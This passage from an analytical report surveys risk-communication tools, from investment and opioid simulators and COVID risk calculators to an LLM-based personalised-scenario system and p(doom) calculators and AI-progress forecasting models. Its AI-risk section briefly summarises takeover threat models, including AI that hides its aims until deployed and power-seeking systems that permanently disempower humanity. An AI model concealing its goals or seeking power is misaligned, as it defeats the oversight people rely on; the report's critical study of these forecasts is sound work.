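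| Average share in the risky fund, among the 384 who finished | Description | Sampled final values | Sampled paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 44.9% | 52.7% | 50.3% |
| Seventh decision | 52.1% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Last decision | 45.4% | 49.4% | 47.7% |

Sampling raised risk-taking at first, but the description group had largely caught up by the seventh decision. The researchers suggest that a simulation can replace some of the experience investors would otherwise gain from real results. Sampling did not reduce how often people traded or change how they reacted to gains and losses. A later version of the paper, *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2017), concludes more cautiously that simulations seem to change how people see risk in the short term but not how they invest over longer periods.

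Sampling improved accuracy only modestly. The true chance of ending with less than the original investment was 17%. The average estimate was 31% in the description group, 30% among those who sampled final values and 28% among those who sampled paths. The researchers think sampling may have had less of an advantage than in earlier experiments because of the bar chart, which most of those experiments did not give the comparison group.

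### A failed replication

In *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024) rebuilt the four tools from the 2013 study, with feedback from that study's first author, and tested them on 3,804 people in Britain. Participants divided about £100 between a stock and a safe deposit in each of 20 rounds.

In the first of the four studies, the stock was the better investment on average. In the second, it had a 2% chance in each round of losing about 70% of its value, which made it slightly worse than the deposit. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one such crash was about a third.

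| Average share in the stock, people new to the game | Stock better on average | Stock worse, with rare crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tool | 53% | 56% |
| Graph | 55% | 53% |
| Sampling only | 50% | 52% |
| Description | 51% | 47% |

In both studies, people who used no tool put just over half their money into the stock. In the first study, the tools made no detectable difference to investments, confidence or beliefs about the stock. Whichever tool they used, people on average estimated a 38% to 40% chance of losing money over the whole game. The true chance was about 12% if returns in each round were independent.

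The clearest difference was in the second study, where people who read the description invested less in the stock than those who used the risk tool. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that the description made the rare crash clearer. But it also gave the expected final value of £100 invested in each option, which was £115.43 for the stock and £117.91 for the deposit, so readers could have seen that the stock was the worse choice from those figures alone.

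The researchers ran two more studies, with 349 people in each, to rule out other explanations. Clearer instructions did not produce an effect, and neither did higher bonuses combined with a slider that had no starting position. The remaining differences from the original study include quarterly returns, which look smaller than annual ones, and 20 rounds with feedback. Feedback can't be the full explanation, because Lejarraga and colleagues found no effect even on the first investment.

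The replication doesn't rule out a small effect. In the three studies where the stock was the better investment, newcomers who used the risk tool put two to four percentage points more into it than those who read the description. Each difference could be due to chance, but all three were in the same direction.

Even a real increase in risk-taking is not always an improvement. Most of these experiments used a risky fund that was likely to beat the safe one, so people who took more risk usually earned more. In the second British study, cautious investing earned slightly more on average, and the risk tool's users took more risk.

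### Simulated experience in medicine

A simulation can also show how the benefits and harms of a treatment develop. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised trials in Germany, one with 300 general practitioners and one with 300 pain specialists. Both trials concerned the long-term use of strong opioids for chronic non-cancer pain, which the evidence does not support.

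Half the doctors in each trial saw a fact box, a table of benefits and harms per 100 patients. The others could press play and watch the same benefits and harms emerge over 12 months of treatment. Unlike the investment tools, this simulation did not have users draw random results. The fact box was a good active control because its numbers were hidden until doctors moved the mouse over them, so both groups had to interact with the material.

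The two formats produced similar gains in accuracy, but the doctors later reported different prescribing.

| Difference after nine months, simulation compared with fact box (patients per 100) | General practitioners | Pain specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed strong opioids | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Prescribed weak opioids | −4.9 | −3.2 |
| Offered measures to reduce opioid use | +2.3 | +6.4 |

If these reports are accurate, the simulation changed doctors' behaviour without helping them understand the numbers better than the fact box did. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that seeing harms build up over time may have strengthened doctors' resolve to stop treatment earlier, but they did not test this. The reports are uncertain because the researchers did not check prescription records. At the follow-up, they also showed doctors their earlier intentions and asked them to adjust those figures, which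 could have anchored the answers. Nearly 30% of the doctors had dropped out by then. Fewer than 5% had run the simulation more than once or used its filters, so any effect came mostly from a single viewing.

*Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids With Descriptive and Simulated Experience Risk Formats* reports a trial with 300 pharmacists in which both a fact box and a simulation improved accuracy on the numbers, but the fact box did so more often. For medical tests, Wegwarth and colleagues cite some studies in which sampling helped people understand what a positive result means, and others in which it did not.

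### From the laboratory to real portfolios

The evidence that sampling improves accuracy is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it raises risk-taking for long. Bradbury and her co-authors found better estimates in repeated experiments, while the gap in risk-taking narrowed in their own study of longer-term investing. But the British replication found no gain in accuracy either, and a good chart or table can provide much of the same benefit. Behavioural Finance Solutions, a company, helped fund the Zurich and German experiments, which is another reason to give weight to the independent replication.

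Participants in these experiments also had little to lose, whereas someone with €100,000 in a pension fund loses €20,000 when it falls by a fifth. In the first of the 2013 experiments, the average payment was about €1. The British participants earned average bonuses of between £0.27 and £0.61. In the German study, 20 of the people who finished received the final value of a €100 investment funded by the researchers, and the smallest of these payments was €87.80.

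Real losses can affect people for decades. Hertwig and Wulff cite research showing that people who lived through economic shocks such as the Great Depression later took fewer financial risks. A simulated crash lasts a second and costs the investor no money, so someone who stays calm through 30 simulated outcomes may still panic and sell when the market falls.

A simulator can also make its assumptions feel like experience to the people using it. The Zurich students drew from 5,042 overlapping one-year returns from only 20 years of share prices, so they could never draw a crash worse than any in that period. A trial with real investors would therefore need to follow their accounts through a market fall and compare how much they sold with how much similar investors sold after being randomly assigned a clear chart instead.

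## Pandemic risk tools and personalised scenario writing

An investment simulator briefly shows people many possible results. Another approach, which psychologists call episodic simulation, is to have people imagine one bad outcome in detail, in their own home and with people they know. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at Duke University combined this with local infection figures, and people's sense of risk moved towards those figures. A newer system uses language models to help people write such a scenario, but it doesn't show them how likely the scenario is.

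### An imagined dinner party and a local risk figure

For *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception*, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021) first surveyed 303 Americans. Respondents' sense of the risk was probably inaccurate, but it predicted how closely they followed public health guidelines, so correcting it seemed worthwhile.

In the main experiment, 735 other people rated the risk of 15 activities, such as grocery shopping or eating in a restaurant. One group then imagined hosting a dinner for friends and relatives, whom they named. In this scenario, a guest coughs at the table and tests positive three days later, so the host has to call everyone and tell them to get tested. A second group imagined the same thing happening to a stranger. A third imagined a family of rabbits that fall ill after eating spoiled food, and a fourth was given no scenario.

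Participants next guessed the chance that at least one person in a local group of 5 to 500 people had the virus, and learned the actual figure for their county. In *Risks, real and imagined*, a commentary on the research, Bulley and Schacter (2021) give the example of someone who guessed 19% for a group of 25 when the right answer was 33%. That implies about 1.6% of people in the county were infected, since 1 − 0.984²⁵ is 33%. At the same infection rate, a group of 100 would have an 80% chance of including an infected person. The chance of catching the virus in a group is lower than the chance that someone there has it.

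Bates reports in *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, a Duke news release, that people who had underestimated the risk then became more wary of almost all the activities, while those who had overestimated it became more relaxed about 12 of the 15. Their willingness to take part changed too. The changes were larger for people who were more surprised, and imagining a COVID story beforehand strengthened this effect. The changes were still there one to three weeks later.

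The experiment does not show how accurate people became. Participants rated each activity on a scale from 1 to 5 that did not correspond to percentages, so the researchers could tell only whether ratings had moved in the right direction. Participants also reported only what they would be willing to do if the authorities lifted all restrictions, and the researchers did not follow them to see whether they went to fewer parties.

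It is also unclear whether the story had to be about the participant. Bates reports that the change lasted best among people who had imagined their own friends and family. But the research team later wrote, in *Scenario-Based Messages on Social Media Motivate COVID-19 Information Seeking* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues), that a COVID story improved learning whether or not it was about the person imagining it. The paper also describes a test of Facebook adverts on 221,829 users. Adverts offering the risk "at your favorite restaurant" had a click rate of 12.0%, compared with 8.8% for "in your area" and 6.6% for "in the U.S." In a follow-up experiment with 4,233 paid participants, "a restaurant" attracted as much interest as "your favorite restaurant". A concrete setting may therefore matter more than a personal one, at least for getting people to look up a risk.

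The personal story did have a distinct effect on people aged 60 and over. One to three weeks later, they saw more risk in everyday activities than older people who had imagined the stranger or the rabbits. *Imagining a Personalized Scenario Selectively Increases Perceived Risk of Viral Transmission* reports that older participants tended to forget the numbers in the meantime. They also said they had looked up more information about local risk, but Bulley and Schacter point out that their estimates had not become more accurate. They may simply have become more cautious, whatever the real risk was. (This analysis covers 546 people, who appear to be the three groups from the main experiment that imagined something, so it is not independent evidence.)

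### The same approach on a public website

Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation*, added parts of the experiment to a risk map that millions of people had already used. The site replaced the long imagination exercise with short comparisons, such as likening an event with 50 people to a supermarket or a restaurant. Users could also take a quiz about four places in their area and compare their guesses with the calculated risks.

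They tended to guess too high for a coffee shop with 20 people, and too low for a cinema with 100 or a graduation ceremony with 1,000. They may not have realised how quickly the chance grows with the size of the crowd, or they may not have moved the slider far enough from its default value, which appears to have been 50%.

After the quiz, users were asked whether they were now more or less willing to attend events, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

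| Average guess | Users who answered | Average change in willingness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 points too low | 751 | −0.51 |
| Within 10 points | 874 | −0.28 |
| More than 10 points too high | 593 | −0.01 |

The site seems to have made people more cautious in general. If the quiz had worked only by correcting mistakes, people who were already about right would not have changed, and those who had guessed too high would have become more willing to go out. But the site may only have prompted people to say they were more cautious, because the question appeared directly below the feedback and there was no comparison group. The site also never asked about willingness beforehand, so users had to judge for themselves how much theirs had changed.

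A more recent experiment by the same team had a comparison group. Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination*, gave people feedback on how well protected they probably were against COVID-19. This brought perceived risk closer to actual risk by 0.35 SD, while the comparison group's material, taken from a national public health organisation, had no effect (−0.03 SD). The new beliefs lasted two months. By then, participants reported getting vaccinated at 2 to 14 times the national rate, but people who volunteer for a vaccine study may be keener on vaccines than most people.

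Users' politics and values can also affect how they respond. On the risk map, quiz feedback had less influence on users from conservative counties. *An Online Application to Explain Community Immunity with Personalized Avatars* reports a randomised trial of a tool that showed how vaccination protects a community. The tool raised perceived risk and strengthened intentions to get vaccinated, mainly among people with a collectivist outlook. Some of the effects were negative among more individualist participants.

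### A risk budget

microCOVID, a free calculator that volunteers built during the pandemic, gave users a risk budget, whereas most risk calculators leave them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The microCOVID Project defined one microCOVID as a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Its standard budget was a 1% chance per year, which is 10,000 microCOVIDs, or about 192 a week. One contributor said in IEEE Spectrum's *These Technologists Are Trying to Make COVID-19 Risk Assessment* that users could budget microCOVIDs the way they budget dollars.

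Suppose Priya wants to visit a friend who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being infected. The project estimated that spending an hour indoors with an infected person without masks carried a 14% chance of catching the virus. Priya's risk is 0.001 × 0.14, or 140 microCOVIDs, so a one-hour visit fits her weekly budget but a two-hour visit doesn't. If she wears a surgical mask, her risk halves and she can stay for two hours.

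The budget depends on a judgement about how much risk is reasonable. The microCOVID Project's *Q&A* explains that for a healthy person under 40, a 1% chance of infection carried about the same risk of lasting harm as a year of driving (roughly 0.1%). It also argues that the pandemic would stay manageable in most of the United States if everyone kept to 1%. More vulnerable people, and those living with someone vulnerable, could choose a budget one-tenth as large.

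A budget can encourage people to take more risk as well as less. Someone who has used only 50 of their 192 microCOVIDs by Saturday may decide to go out. In the microCOVID Project's *microCOVID Risk Tracker*, a member of a shared house recalls that before the housemates found the calculator, they needed group agreement for almost any social contact. The subtitle, "How our house got our lives back", suggests that the calculator was at least partly a way for them to do more.

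No published study appears to have measured whether microCOVID made its users' beliefs more accurate or changed how many people they met. When Sinclair and her co-authors published their website study in 2023, they knew of no earlier research on whether such dashboards affected people's intentions or risk tolerance.

### The As-If Machine

The Duke researchers wrote the dinner party story themselves and had participants fill in the guests. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a different story for each person. The system returns no estimate, so it is not a risk calculator.

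The user first fills in a form about their life. Four language-model agents, which are programs that each have a separate task, then use the answers:

- The Initializer writes an opening in which the event begins to affect this particular person. For a courier, it might be a navigation app failing on the first delivery of the day.
- The Predictor works out how the event would go on to affect the person's life.
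- The Storyteller combines the opening and the effects into a plot.
- The Autocompleter uses the plot to suggest the next few words whenever the user pauses.

The user sees the opening and continues the story, pressing Tab to accept the Autocompleter's suggestion or typing something else. Early testers disliked being told what they felt, so the researchers stopped the Autocompleter from describing the user's thoughts or emotions. Users accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, or 17%. Some suggestions were badly wrong, including one that mentioned a call to an aunt who had died.

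Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system in two randomised experiments. In the first, with 1,007 American adults, one group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, with 894 people, one group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. In both experiments, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

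| Effect of the As-If Machine (SD) | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Felt closeness, or "psychological closeness" in the researchers' terms, is how real and relevant a risk seems to a person's own life. The science experiment measured it partly by asking participants whether they could clearly imagine how funding cuts would affect them. They had just spent six minutes imagining those effects, so it would be surprising if their answers hadn't changed.

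The expert stories differed from the personalised ones in plot as well as in personal detail. In the science experiment, the expert story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, which is a more hopeful subject than a long wait for a specialist. The difference of 0.36 SD could therefore come from the plot, the personal details or the act of writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the system only as a whole.

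The table also shows that a risk can feel closer without people becoming more supportive of a policy. Subtracting the first row from the second suggests that the expert story about science made the issue feel 0.44 SD closer than unrelated writing did. The same calculation for attitudes gives −0.06 SD, so people who read the story were no more supportive of science funding than people who had written about a celebrity.

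### Prior familiarity

In the science experiment, the As-If Machine mainly affected people who had said beforehand that they knew little about science funding.

| Effect in the science experiment (SD) | Less familiar with the issue | More familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert story | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert story | 0.32 | Near zero |
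| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.21 | Near zero |

The satellite experiment changed attitudes in both groups. The effects again tended to be larger among people who knew less, but this difference was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that attitudes to science funding changed less than attitudes to satellite cybersecurity because people had already made up their minds about it. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's politics predicted their views on it better. But the researchers also changed the questions between the experiments. One of the two attitude questions about science was how much people had benefited from American science over the past decade, and a story about a future waiting list gives them little reason to change their answer. The satellite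 experiment used seven questions, all more directly about the policy.

Other research also suggests that imagining a risk has less effect when people already have a picture of it. In *A Terrible Future*, people who imagined a terrorist attack rated the risk of terrorism no higher than the comparison group did, possibly because news coverage had already made such attacks easy to picture. *Thinking of future as an older individual increases perceived risks* reports that imagining old age raised people's perceived risk of age-related diseases but not of COVID-19. Participants seem to have already overestimated the COVID-19 risk, which would have left little room for their estimates to rise.

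### Vividness and accuracy

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Imagining the Future* applies a similar idea to new risks, which people have to imagine by piecing together memories of other experiences. In a 2020 survey, young Americans overestimated their own risk of dying from COVID-19 and elderly Americans underestimated theirs. How easily someone can imagine an illness depends on their past experiences, which may have little to do with their actual risk.

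The As-If Machine makes an event easier to imagine but gives no estimate of how likely it is. Suppose one kind of satellite attack has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade and another has a 0.1% chance. If both would disrupt the user's day in the same way, the system could write the same story for each, and they would feel equally close. Neither of the two experiments included participants' estimates of the event's likelihood among its main outcomes, so there is no way to tell whether their beliefs became more or less accurate.

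Many participants doubted their own stories. Some thought a 14-month wait was unrealistic. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive criticisms were about plausibility, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes moved further in the satellite experiment than in the science experiment even though such complaints were more common, so a story evidently doesn't have to convince everyone of its details to be persuasive.

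Some participants probably learned something true. About a third of the positive comments on the satellite story described discovering how much of daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. Learning this could justify a change of attitude even if the person's estimate of the risk stayed the same, though it isn't evidence about how likely an attack is.

Felt closeness is also weak evidence that people will act. Participants answered within minutes of finishing their stories, and nobody checked later what they did. The closest measure to behaviour was whether they intended to vote against politicians who cut satellite security. As with the role-play climate workshops, an intention stated straight after an absorbing exercise may not last. Writing about a personal problem can also distract from the policy. In the science experiment, 13% of the critical comments came from people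 who had focused on their own medical problem and thought less about research funding.

### Persuasion in either direction

Whoever sets up the As-If Machine chooses the event, and both experiments used events that support the case for more public spending. An opponent of satellite spending could have used the same system to write about a user whose local clinic closed because the money went to satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the system could make even an invented risk feel personal. Pleasant stories can instead make a risk seem smaller. Bulley and Schacter cite a study in which people who imagined an enjoyable trip then saw less risk of catching COVID-19.

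Ashkinaze and colleagues think the danger is smaller than with ordinary AI-generated propaganda, because users write much of the story themselves and can reject any suggestion. But the opening and the plot come from a scenario the user did not choose, and users who accepted little of the AI's text ended up with much the same attitudes as those who accepted a lot. Feeling in control of the story made no difference to attitudes. These are only correlations, but they give no sign that rejecting suggestions protects people. Disliking AI did not protect them either. The researchers also told participants the general scenario in advance, but a less scrupulous operator could leave out that warning.

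The objection also applies to expert-written stories and charity appeals, which push people in the direction their authors want. It is stronger for AI because one operator can produce a different story for every reader.

Real risk figures can limit how much the author controls a scenario's effect. The Duke researchers chose a frightening story, but participants who had overestimated the local risk still became more relaxed once they saw the numbers. This limit may not last, because older participants tended to forget the numbers but keep their heightened sense of risk.

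## Calculators and simulators for AI catastrophe

Unlike the As-If Machine, a calculator for AI catastrophe gives the user a probability. This probability, called p(doom), is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of control.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how the term reached the wider public in September 2026, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the risk at 10%, 20% or more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

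Two kinds of tool are meant to give guesses about AI catastrophe more structure. A multiplying calculator splits the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplies the user's estimates of how likely each one is. A simulator models how quickly AI will improve and gives dates when it might reach certain abilities. In both, the inputs are mostly the user's opinions about AI, whereas a heart-risk calculator uses facts such as age and blood pressure.

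### Six steps to 5%

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one path to catastrophe into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. It estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
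| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

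Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. He puts the third step at 40% because AI might hide its aims until people start using it, but developers might also be able to train most power-seeking out of their systems. His main reasons for doubting the fourth step include the chance that smaller accidents could prompt people to act before a very costly one.

He calls the result highly unstable. His central estimate ranged from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high estimates for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

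In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the six steps, so readers cannot tell which of them he had changed his mind about. The original figures are also out of date as a forecast. Someone who now considers the first step certain but keeps his other five figures would get an overall estimate of 7.9%.

Small changes to several steps can add up to a large change in the result. If a user raises every step by ten percentage points, capped at 100%, the calculation becomes:

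75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 100% = 12.7%

The result is now about 13%, two and a half times the original. Lowering every step by ten points instead gives 1.6%. Few people could explain why a step deserves 65% and not 75%, yet changes of that size at every step move the result from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 8.

### Added, dependent and missing steps

The number of steps also affects the result. Suppose a cautious user never gives any step a probability above 90%. The highest possible answer is 53% with six steps, 28% with 12, and 12% with 20, even if the extra steps only divide the same path more finely.

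To check for this problem, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent. He also points out that using fewer steps can mislead, since a single broad step can hide several things that all have to happen.

Many of the steps depend on one another, but multiplying the probabilities is still correct as long as the user answers each question assuming the earlier steps have happened. That is hard, because by the fourth step the user has to imagine a world in which companies have strong reasons to use powerful AI and safe versions are much harder to build. Someone who pictures today's world instead might answer 30% rather than 65%, which would lower the final result from 5.1% to 2.4%.

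A catastrophe could also happen by a path that the calculator leaves out. Carlsmith therefore treats his result as a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two for other ways AI could seize power. His estimate also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and anything after 2070. If those other dangers also had a 5% chance, independent of the first, the combined risk would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

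All three problems tend to make the answer too low. Carlsmith also says his own answer could be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discusses AI with are already worried about it.

### Calculators on the web

Carlsmith tried out his argument in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet that accepts a range for each input and draws random values from that range. Others have since built tools specifically for AI risk.

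*It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone, take this* describes a calculator in which users draw their own diagram of claims. They set the probabilities of the basic claims with sliders, then join claims with AND, OR and NOT. AND multiplies the probabilities of the claims it joins, as in Carlsmith's argument. OR allows several paths to the same outcome, so a user who thinks of a missing path can add it.

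*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington) presents a tree of possible threats that a team built in 2026 at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Users choose a period, such as the next 30 years, and set the probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI and of one with other causes. They can then divide the AI branch into more specific threats, see which assumptions affect the total most, and compare their answers with other people's. The team wanted people with very different views to use the same tree, so it tried to make every part a mathematical statement that nobody could dispute.

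Results from different calculators are hard to compare because they measure different outcomes. rajjha's *I measured existential AI risk to see if it's real* defines its result as the chance that AI could do "Very Bad Things that humans couldn't stop". That could include events far less severe than the permanent loss of power in Carlsmith's sixth step. The chance that AI *could* do such things is also higher than the chance that it will.

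Some of the tools come from people who want users to be concerned. The about page of neoneye's *P(doom) calculator* links to campaign groups such as PauseAI and to videos and a book that warn about AI. A sceptical user might reasonably wonder who chose the questions, though the links don't show that the calculation is biased.

### From 2.76% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published his calculation twice, 14 months apart. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) starts from the podcast host Liron Shapira's list of 11 reasons to doubt that AI will end in disaster. Robins gave most of them a probability, such as 15% that AI would still fall short of people at some significant mental task in 2040, and 30% that greater intelligence leads to moral goodness.

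His steps gave a p(doom) of 30.63%. His model includes more than one path to disaster, so this figure is not a single product of probabilities. The calculation below matches his published figure to within rounding error.

| Part of the calculation | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI far beyond human ability exists by 2040 and could be a physical threat | 85% × 99% × 99% | 83.3% |
| If so, it tries to take control | 70% × 50% × 80% | 28% |
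| If it tries, nobody stops it and it does not spare humanity | 80% × 99% | 79.2% |
| If it does not try, the future still goes badly | 20% | 20% |

The two paths together give 83.3% × (28% × 79.2% + 72% × 20%), or 30.5%. The rest comes from a minor path in which AI is not a physical threat but the future still goes badly.

On this reconstruction, about 12 of the 31 percentage points come from futures in which AI never tries to take control. Those 12 points depend almost entirely on the 20% in the last row. Robins estimated an 80% chance that things go well once people have AI that does what they want, and wrote that this figure was "based on nothing but vibes".

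He then reduced the result by multiplying it by three factors:

- 0.75, because past predictions of humanity's doom have failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, mostly saw little risk
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials did not seem alarmed

Together these multiply the estimate by 0.09, reducing it from 30.63% to 2.76%. Before he started, Robins believed the answer was between 1% and 5%. In his second post, he explained that he had applied the discount because the model's answer "seemed far too high".

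The discount also contains a mathematical error. Robins calls the three numbers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability. A probability of 30.63% is odds of 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%. The difference is small here but large at high probabilities. Someone who calculated a 100% chance of doom before the discount would still end up at 9%.

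Later that month, after reading research by the AI company Anthropic, Robins lowered one input, the chance that AI would be aligned with human interests without special effort, from 40% to 15%. This raised the model's answer to about 37.5% and the discounted figure to 3.38%. During a debate recorded in Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins weakened the discount and reached 8%.

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, dropped the discount altogether. The steps now gave 42.22%. He combined this with the superforecasters' latest median of 0.88%, giving their figure a weight of 60%:

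60% × 0.88% + 40% × 42.22% = 17.42%

The arithmetic is correct. Applying each method to both sets of steps shows what caused the increase.

| | Steps from June 2025 (37.5%) | Steps from August 2026 (42.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old discount | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| New weighting | 15.5% | 17.4% |

A year of new evidence about AI raised the answer by less than two percentage points with either method, while the change of method raised it by 12 to 14 points. Robins acknowledges that most of the increase came from the method and that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 50% would have given 22%, and 70% would have given 13%, so the decimals in "17.42%" are false precision.

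### How a simulator forecasts AI progress

Simulators leave out most of these questions and focus on how soon powerful AI will arrive. An early one, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), estimated how much computing power it would take to automate AI research and how much partial automation would speed that research up. With Davidson's own settings, it predicted human-level AI in about 2040. Computing power and software have since improved faster than he assumed, and with updated data the model predicts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

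The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model has three stages. AI first learns to do all of a leading company's coding. It then develops "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Once it can do all AI research, it works on improving itself.

On the project's website, users can change settings such as:

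- how quickly AI's coding ability is growing, and whether each doubling gets easier or harder
- how good AI must be before a company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI
- how fast the supply of computing power and staff will grow
- how quickly AI's research taste improves
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

Some of the starting values come from data, but the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

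*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) offers a simpler version with three inputs. The first is how much AI currently speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that they worked twice as fast as they would without AI, so the extra speed was 1 times their unaided speed. The second input is how long the extra speed takes to double, which he put at five months. The third is the speed-up at which AI could replace all the programmers, which he put at 20 times, or an extra speed of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so on these estimates full automation of coding would arrive in May 2028.

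The other rows in this table each change one input to a different figure that the same post mentions.

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Coding fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 20 times | May 2028 |
| 4 times (average in a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 5 months | 20 times | September 2027 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months (based on staff surveys) | 20 times | November 2027 |
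| 2 times | 5 months | 32 times (median in the full model) | September 2028 |

The date changes by only a year across these rows because growth is exponential. Doubling the required speed-up delays the date by only about one doubling time.

What happens after AI takes over AI research is much more sensitive to the settings. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes a year. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take just over three years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, ten doublings take 26 years. The group's earlier model for *AI 2027* used a ratio of about 70%. In the December 2025 model, the median was 20% longer when better research taste was the only source of progress, but in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster. (The full model also lets computing power grow, so its typical forecast is much faster than 26 years.)

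The simulator gives dates and speeds, not a probability of catastrophe. A user who wants that probability still has to estimate whether the AI would seek power and whether anyone could stop it. The simulator would help mainly with the first of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument.

### How the simulator's forecasts moved

At its release, the AI Futures Model's predicted date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the previous model's from the same group. In one comparison using typical settings, the predicted date for an AI that outperforms the best programmers moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Most of the change came from corrections to the model. For example, the old version had not properly accounted for research getting harder as the easy improvements run out, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI would speed up research.

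In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, put his own median for automated coding at mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Like Robins, he adjusted the result by judgement, but by much less.

The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median had moved to November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

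The largest change came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up that progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

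The model runs many simulations with different combinations of settings, and they responded partly by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

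Filtering can mislead if the model gave the observed acceleration a very low probability. The model's structure may then be wrong, and the few runs that happened to match may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions a different part of the model, the assumption that an AI which is superhuman at AI research will go on to surpass experts in other fields. Sceptics often expect a delay before this happens, because AI may need data from those fields that it cannot collect quickly. METR's estimate concerns only AI research, so it gives these sceptics no reason to change their minds. Users will not discover this disagreement by moving the sliders if every setting shares the assumption.

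### No past catastrophes to check against

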